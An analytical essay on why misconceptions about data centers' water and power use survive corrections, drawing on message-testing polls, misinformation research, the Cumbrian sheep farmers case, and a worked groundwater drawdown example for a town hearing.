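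The result that Masley withdrew comes from *Data Centers* (2026), a memo by the Rainey Center, a think tank, on how to win support for data centers. In May 2026 the center's pollsters told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. The memo reports that support then "swings by a net +31 points," but that figure is the 37% who said the information made them more supportive minus the 6% who said it made them less supportive. The remaining 57% said that it hadn't changed their view or that they weren't sure.

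The question doesn't show how many of the 37% who answered "more supportive" changed sides, because someone who already liked data centers could give that answer, and so could a strong opponent who now objected slightly less. Before hearing about the water, 29% of the voters had a favorable view of data centers. If all of them answered "more supportive," at most 8% of the sample could have moved from opposition or indecision to support. If none of them did, all 37% could have.

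Voters also responded about equally well to all eight of the Rainey Center's arguments for data centers, including the argument that AI will hold down consumer prices. Net results ranged from 24 to 37 points. The net result for the water message rose from 20 points in the Rainey Center's March poll to 31 in May, while Heatmap's polls showed opposition climbing from 51% in February to 71% in May. Responses to the messages probably measure how reasonable a sentence sounds rather than whether people would accept a data center.

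Masley had cited the 31 points as evidence that voters stop worrying about water once they learn the facts. He retracted the claim after a reader explained the problem in the comments. In the retraction, Masley wrote that 31% of people became more supportive, which is also wrong. The correct figure is 37%.

Third Way, a think tank, asked people whether they would support data centers in their state if two of the main problems were solved, so that the centers used no water and passed no electricity costs on to ratepayers. In response, 43% were in support and 41% opposed. In April 2026, Change Research found 53% opposed to building data centers across the country and 65% opposed in their local area. If opposition to an ordinary data center in one's own state falls between those figures, the guarantees lowered it by 12 to 24 points. That would be a large effect, though the comparison is rough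 because the polls come from different firms. Some of the 41% who were still opposed may not have believed that such a data center could exist.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* found that in Germany, raising concerns about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing, increased support for more data centers only marginally. Support varied substantially with the features of the data center described.

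Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle most of this. It would correct a specific false claim about data centers for a random half of participants, measure everyone's belief in the claim and support for data centers, and repeat the questions a few weeks later.

### What corrections do on other subjects

Research on other topics suggests that corrections can change beliefs. In *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), Walter and Murphy combined 65 studies with about 23,600 participants and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief in misinformation, with an average correlation of 0.35 (0 would mean no effect). The effect was 0.48 for false claims invented for the experiments and only 0.14 for real-world ones. Claims about data centers also circulate in the real world, and many people have heard them several times before they hear a correction.

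There is little evidence that corrections backfire. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it hadn't. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same pattern on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and didn't find it. Correcting a false claim about water is therefore unlikely to strengthen people's belief in it.

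The evidence is less clear on how long fact-checks keep false beliefs down. Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and found that they lowered false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But Carey and colleagues (2022) tested COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that the gains didn't persist.

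Changing a belief often leaves the related attitude unchanged. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of statements Donald Trump had made in a convention speech and a debate. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* reports that the fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him.

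An experiment on affordable housing is a closer match, because it also concerns what gets built near people's homes. In May 2024, researchers asked 3,001 American adults whether various statements about such housing were true. They immediately gave one random group the correct answers about its effects on things like crime and property values. When asked again at the end of the survey, that group got 89% of the answers right, compared with 76% in a group that received no corrections. Support for affordable housing was 66.9% in the corrected group and 60.6% in the other, so accuracy rose by 13 points and support by 6. Correcting stereotypes about the residents improved accuracy by more (17 points) but support by less (3 points).

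Corrections worked better for housing next door than for housing farther away, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Correcting beliefs about the effects raised support by 0.14 points on a four-point scale for a building an eighth of a mile away, and by a statistically insignificant 0.06 for housing somewhere in the state. People who expect to live near a project can evidently still respond to facts about it.

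If corrections about data centers worked as well as those about affordable housing, opposition of 75% would fall to about 69%. The drop would probably be smaller, because most people already supported affordable housing and the corrections came from researchers who weren't trying to build any. The researchers also measured support within minutes of the corrections.

Much less research covers whether people stop repeating a claim. In 2012, Nyhan and Reifler studied 1,169 state legislators in nine states and sent a random group of them letters about how a bad fact-check could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to receive a negative rating afterward, though so few received one that the size of the effect is uncertain. Politicians who repeat false numbers about data centers might respond to the same pressure, but anonymous social media accounts have no reputation to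 protect.

### Rebuttals that answer a different claim

A resident may worry about the town's water supply in August and get an answer about the nation's supply over a year. If this mismatch is why rebuttals fail, facts about how a site gets its water should persuade more people than comparisons with other water users.

The best evidence comes from Milltown Partners, which tested messages on 6,872 registered voters. StrategyCorp's *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), a consultancy's advice to Canadian developers, lists the share of voters who found each water message convincing.

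| Message about data centers' water | Found it convincing |
|---|---|
| The site cools with reclaimed wastewater | 64% |
| Closed-loop cooling recycles the same water | 61% |
| Less water than 1% of irrigated corn | 45% |
| Less water than half a golf course | 44% |
| 0.2% of freshwater use | 43% |
| A fraction of one farm's use on a hot afternoon | 40% |
| An hour of PlayStation compared with 200 AI prompts | 27% |

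The pattern fits a mismatch between the rebuttals and the objections. StrategyCorp's explanation is that voters see comparisons as deflection. Voters may also have noticed that a comparison doesn't show whether a town will have enough water.

*Data Centers Use Less Water Than Almond Farms—and Do More Good* (2026), from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, is a typical rebuttal by comparison. It calls fears about water even more unreasonable than fears about electric bills. Like the comparisons with golf courses, it leaves out local capacity, so a reader could accept every number and still not know whether a town's treatment plant can serve a data center.

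Milltown's numbers are also limited because people can find a message convincing without supporting a data center. The second most convincing message is incomplete, since a site with a closed cooling loop indoors may still evaporate water outdoors.

### Reasons that remain after a correction

Most opponents have more than one reason. If that is why opposition persists, even fully correcting one belief should win over few of them.

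In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 71% opposed a local data center. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, 18% of them, or about 13% of all adults, mentioned water. If all of them learned that the water claim was false and changed sides, 58% would still be opposed. The true effect could be smaller, because some of them also object to noise or bills, or larger, because people who didn't mention water may still give it some weight.

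Comments at public meetings are similarly varied. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used a language model to classify about 10,000 passages from 1,707 local government meetings that discussed data centers. Of the 15 topics they charted, land use came up most often, followed by electricity and infrastructure. Water was sixth. Positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials discussed data centers, but negative remarks led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

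The model's coding of tone matched the researchers' only about three-quarters of the time, but it rarely coded criticism as praise. A more serious limit is that people who speak at hearings feel strongly, so the meetings show what officials hear rather than what residents as a whole think. Even a good answer from an official about water addresses only one of the topics that residents raise.

People can also expect a data center to cause harm without opposing it. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that in the November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, about two-thirds expected a local data center to raise electricity prices, but only 32% opposed one. So at least a third of all respondents, and more than half of those who expected higher prices, did not object despite expecting them. Many people at that time evidently thought the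 benefits were worth it. It is therefore no surprise that people can keep opposing a project after they stop believing it will cause a particular harm.

Together with Third Way's 41% figure, this is the best-supported explanation for why opposition persists after a good rebuttal, though it doesn't explain why the false claims persist.

### Who is speaking, and whether anyone can check

People may also distrust whoever makes the correction. If so, the same fact should persuade more people when it comes from someone with nothing to gain. According to T&D World's *Utilities Can Help Close the Public Knowledge Gap on Data Centers*, consumers in one research project found independent voices, such as environmental groups and energy experts, the most compelling. Forty-six percent trusted their electric provider to give factual information about data centers. In the Blue Rose survey for Climate Power,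 voters chose their governor as the better protector against data centers' harms in 66% of head-to-head comparisons, and the Trump administration in 44%.

Third Way's online focus group of 100 swing voters in June 2026 gives some idea of how distrust works. Most participants didn't find OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to Congress persuasive or truthful, including those who hadn't known who he was. "He's selling his own medicine," one said. In another clip, the investor Kevin O'Leary promised jobs from a data center campus in Utah, and the commentator Tucker Carlson questioned whether they would be worth it. Participants overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, including many liberals who said they rarely agreed with him.

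These results come from asking people whom they trust or showing them a speaker they dislike. A better test would show everyone the same statement about water, randomly attributed to a developer, a utility or a university hydrologist.

Distrust may also be a sensible response to claims that nobody outside the company can check. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 40% chance that a data center would strain the town's water supply, and the developer says it won't. A developer would probably say that either way, so the resident has no reason to change the estimate.

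Now suppose the developer signs a contract with a low daily limit, a public meter and heavy penalties. Perhaps nine in ten developers would sign if their site could stay within the limit, but only one in ten would if it couldn't. A resident who had put the risk at 40% should now put it at about 7%, since (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a resident can ignore a true assurance without being stubborn, and why a binding promise can succeed where the assurance failed.

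Many residents can't check what they hear, because companies, utilities and NDAs keep much of the information secret. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July 2026 poll of 2,202 registered voters, found that 77% were concerned that officials negotiate data center agreements without public input, the same share as were concerned about higher electricity bills. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) calls for a law requiring companies to report their projected and actual water use, including peak demand. If false claims about water persist because residents lack information, they should fade faster in places that publish such reports, but nobody seems to have compared those places with others.

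People in the industry disagree about how much companies can gain from better communication. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* includes Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute among those who want companies to make a stronger case for what communities gain, though Lyman also proposes paying residents dividends from the tax revenue. Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, says that programs that address a problem work better than new messages about it. Drew Pusateri of OpenAI doubts that even better terms would change opinion much if people's real objection is to AI. Polls support Shaw's view over relying on messaging alone, since changing the terms of a hypothetical project seems to sway more people than adding context does.

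### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The public is sometimes right to doubt experts. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. The following month the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks because they thought the cesium would bind to clay in the soil and stop reaching the grass. But the soil on these hills was acidic and peaty, so the cesium stayed available to plants. Some farms were still under restrictions in 2012.

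Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, interviewed the farmers and described the case in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). The farmers had heard scientists confidently state a general result, then watched it fail on their own land. The scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew. Researchers fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when they can't roam, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear site had contributed to the contamination. A reactor fire there had released radioactive material in 1957, and officials had been secretive about it.

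Wynne concluded that the farmers were judging the experts partly by how the institutions behind them had behaved, not failing to understand the science. That is reasonable when you can't check the measurements yourself. The scientists' mistake resembles a common one about data centers. Their claims were true of clay soils, just as a national average may be true of the country, but neither shows what will happen in a particular place.

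The comparison is limited because the farmers knew their land in detail, while many people who repeat claims about data centers have never lived near one. A commenter on Masley's essay who has written about the Cumbrian study also argues that Wynne concludes more than the interviews support, because the farmers' suspicion centered on one government-owned nuclear plant. If so, the case is weaker evidence of a general distrust of experts, but it still suggests that an institution's own record matters. In Wisconsin, the relevant records would be those of Foxconn and the local development agency more than that of the technology industry in general.

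### Errors in the rebuttals

Some rebuttals are wrong, and residents who catch an error have a reason to discount the next correction. The Rainey Center's best-performing argument with voters, with a net result of 37 points, is that there have been many lies about data centers and that "the truth" is that new ones recycle water and bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. Some new data centers do bring their own power, but many connect to the grid, which is why their forecast demand raised prices in PJM's capacity auctions. The water claim has the same problem as other claims about closed loops.

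The survey also describes the Ratepayer Protection Pledge inconsistently. Voters were asked in one question whether their views change on "knowing that tech companies are required to build their own power," but a later question describes the pledge as voluntary, with no legal enforcement mechanism. Only 15% thought the voluntary pledge was sufficient.

The magazine Reason wrote in May 2026 that Americans wrongly believe data centers are driving up their electric bills, and that the evidence suggests the exact opposite. Most of the studies that support this claim end in 2024, before PJM's capacity costs jumped, so a household in Ohio had good reason to disagree.

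Opponents make errors at least as large, such as the claim that every email uses a bottle of water. But when a company campaigning to correct the public presents a false figure about water as the truth, it weakens its own claim to be the reliable source. A resident who repeats a false figure may just lose an argument. No study of data centers seems to have measured how much this difference matters, so the explanation is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

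### Repetition and the continued influence effect

False claims may also survive because people rarely or never hear the correction. The claim that electricity bills rose 267% had circulated for about nine months before PolitiFact rated it. Masley says the figure came from a point on the grid near a recently closed New York nuclear plant, which would make it even less informative about data centers.

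Masley blames years of news coverage in which reporters repeated local worries without checking them against the amounts of water or power involved. Masley argues that people now mistake these claims for expert consensus, and resist corrections for the same reason they rightly resist arguments against vaccines. In *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, Masley accuses the media organization of editing together false claims from residents who live far from any data center. In one clip, a speaker implies that the daily operations of Meta's Georgia site drained the state's water, when the family that complained about the site blamed its construction.

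The continued influence effect occurs when people accept a correction but still reason from the false claim, so hearing a good correction may not be enough. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the materials to explain the smoke and explosions. The effect was much weaker when the correction also gave another cause for the fire, such as arson.

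In Newton County, Georgia, telling people that Meta's servers didn't use up the Morris family's well water similarly removes an explanation for the family's brown water without supplying another. Adding that construction might have disturbed the sediment gives them a possible explanation that fits the family's account. It is less flattering to Meta, which may be why a company would leave it out.

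The continued influence effect, in which misinformation still affects people after it has been corrected, is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found a remaining effect of about 0.05 as a correlation. It was larger when people had heard the claim several times, when the claim came from a credible source, and when the correction arrived late. All three apply to the 267% claim, so it may persist more than the average claim. No study has tested this directly on data centers.

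### "It will drain our wells"

At a hypothetical hearing on a data center in a small town that relies on groundwater, a resident says the project will drain people's wells. The developer's representative replies that data centers use less than 1% of the country's water. Both the fear and the reply are common.

The reply that American data centers withdraw only about 0.2% as much water as public water systems is true, but it is almost irrelevant to local residents. The 100 MW example site takes 308,000 gallons on an average day, which is less than a thousandth of 1% of the national total. In a town the size of Lochbuie, Colorado, that would increase demand by 45%, and the site would need far more on its hottest day.

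The representative didn't mention any of that, say where the town would get the water, or address the groundwater that contractors might pump out during construction.

The resident left things out too. According to the Water Foundation, municipal systems supply 97% of data centers' water, so a data center rarely pumps its own water from under its neighbors. If this one buys from the town, its effect on the resident's well depends partly on how much more the town pumps and how close the town's wells are. The resident also didn't say how deep the private well is, or whether its water level was already falling because of farms or new houses. If the resident is thinking of Newton County's brown water, the worry is about construction, which calls for different safeguards from cooling.

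A rough calculation shows why neither side can settle the matter with percentages. When a well pumps steadily for a long time, the fall in the water level nearby (the drawdown) is approximately

drawdown = Q ÷ (2πT) × ln(R ÷ r)

where Q is the pumping rate, T is the aquifer's transmissivity (how easily water flows through it), r is the distance from the pumping well, and R is the distance at which the effect fades to nothing. Suppose the town pumps an extra 308,000 gallons a day, or about 41,000 cubic feet, from a well 1,000 feet from the resident's, and the effect fades out at 10,000 feet. In a productive sand and gravel aquifer with a transmissivity of 5,000 square feet per day, the resident's water level falls by about 3 feet. In a poorer aquifer with a transmissivity of 500, it falls by about 30 feet.

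If the resident's pump sits 20 feet below the water level, the well keeps working in the productive aquifer and goes dry in the poorer one. Whether the resident is right about the data center therefore depends on the ground beneath the town. Real aquifers are less uniform than the formula assumes, so a town would need a hydrologist to test its own.

A reply that addressed the worry would start with facts about the site. The representative might say that the cooling design needs at most 50,000 gallons a day, that the contract makes this a legal limit, and that the extra pumping would lower the water in the nearest private well by half a foot to 5 feet, an estimate the company will pay for a test to narrow. An independent hydrologist would measure nearby wells before construction to prevent later disputes about their original condition. The company would publish its daily water use and the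 readings from the monitoring wells. If the water level fell below an agreed point, the site would have to switch to dry cooling, and the company would repair or replace any well that failed.

An agreement like DeForest's would protect a well this close only against contamination, so it would also need to cover wells that run dry.

The representative could still mention the national figure to answer someone who thinks data centers are using up the country's water. The resident might believe the new answer and still oppose the project because of the noise, or because it would replace the fields across the road. A well study can't resolve those objections, but the council would know that the dispute was no longer about the wells.
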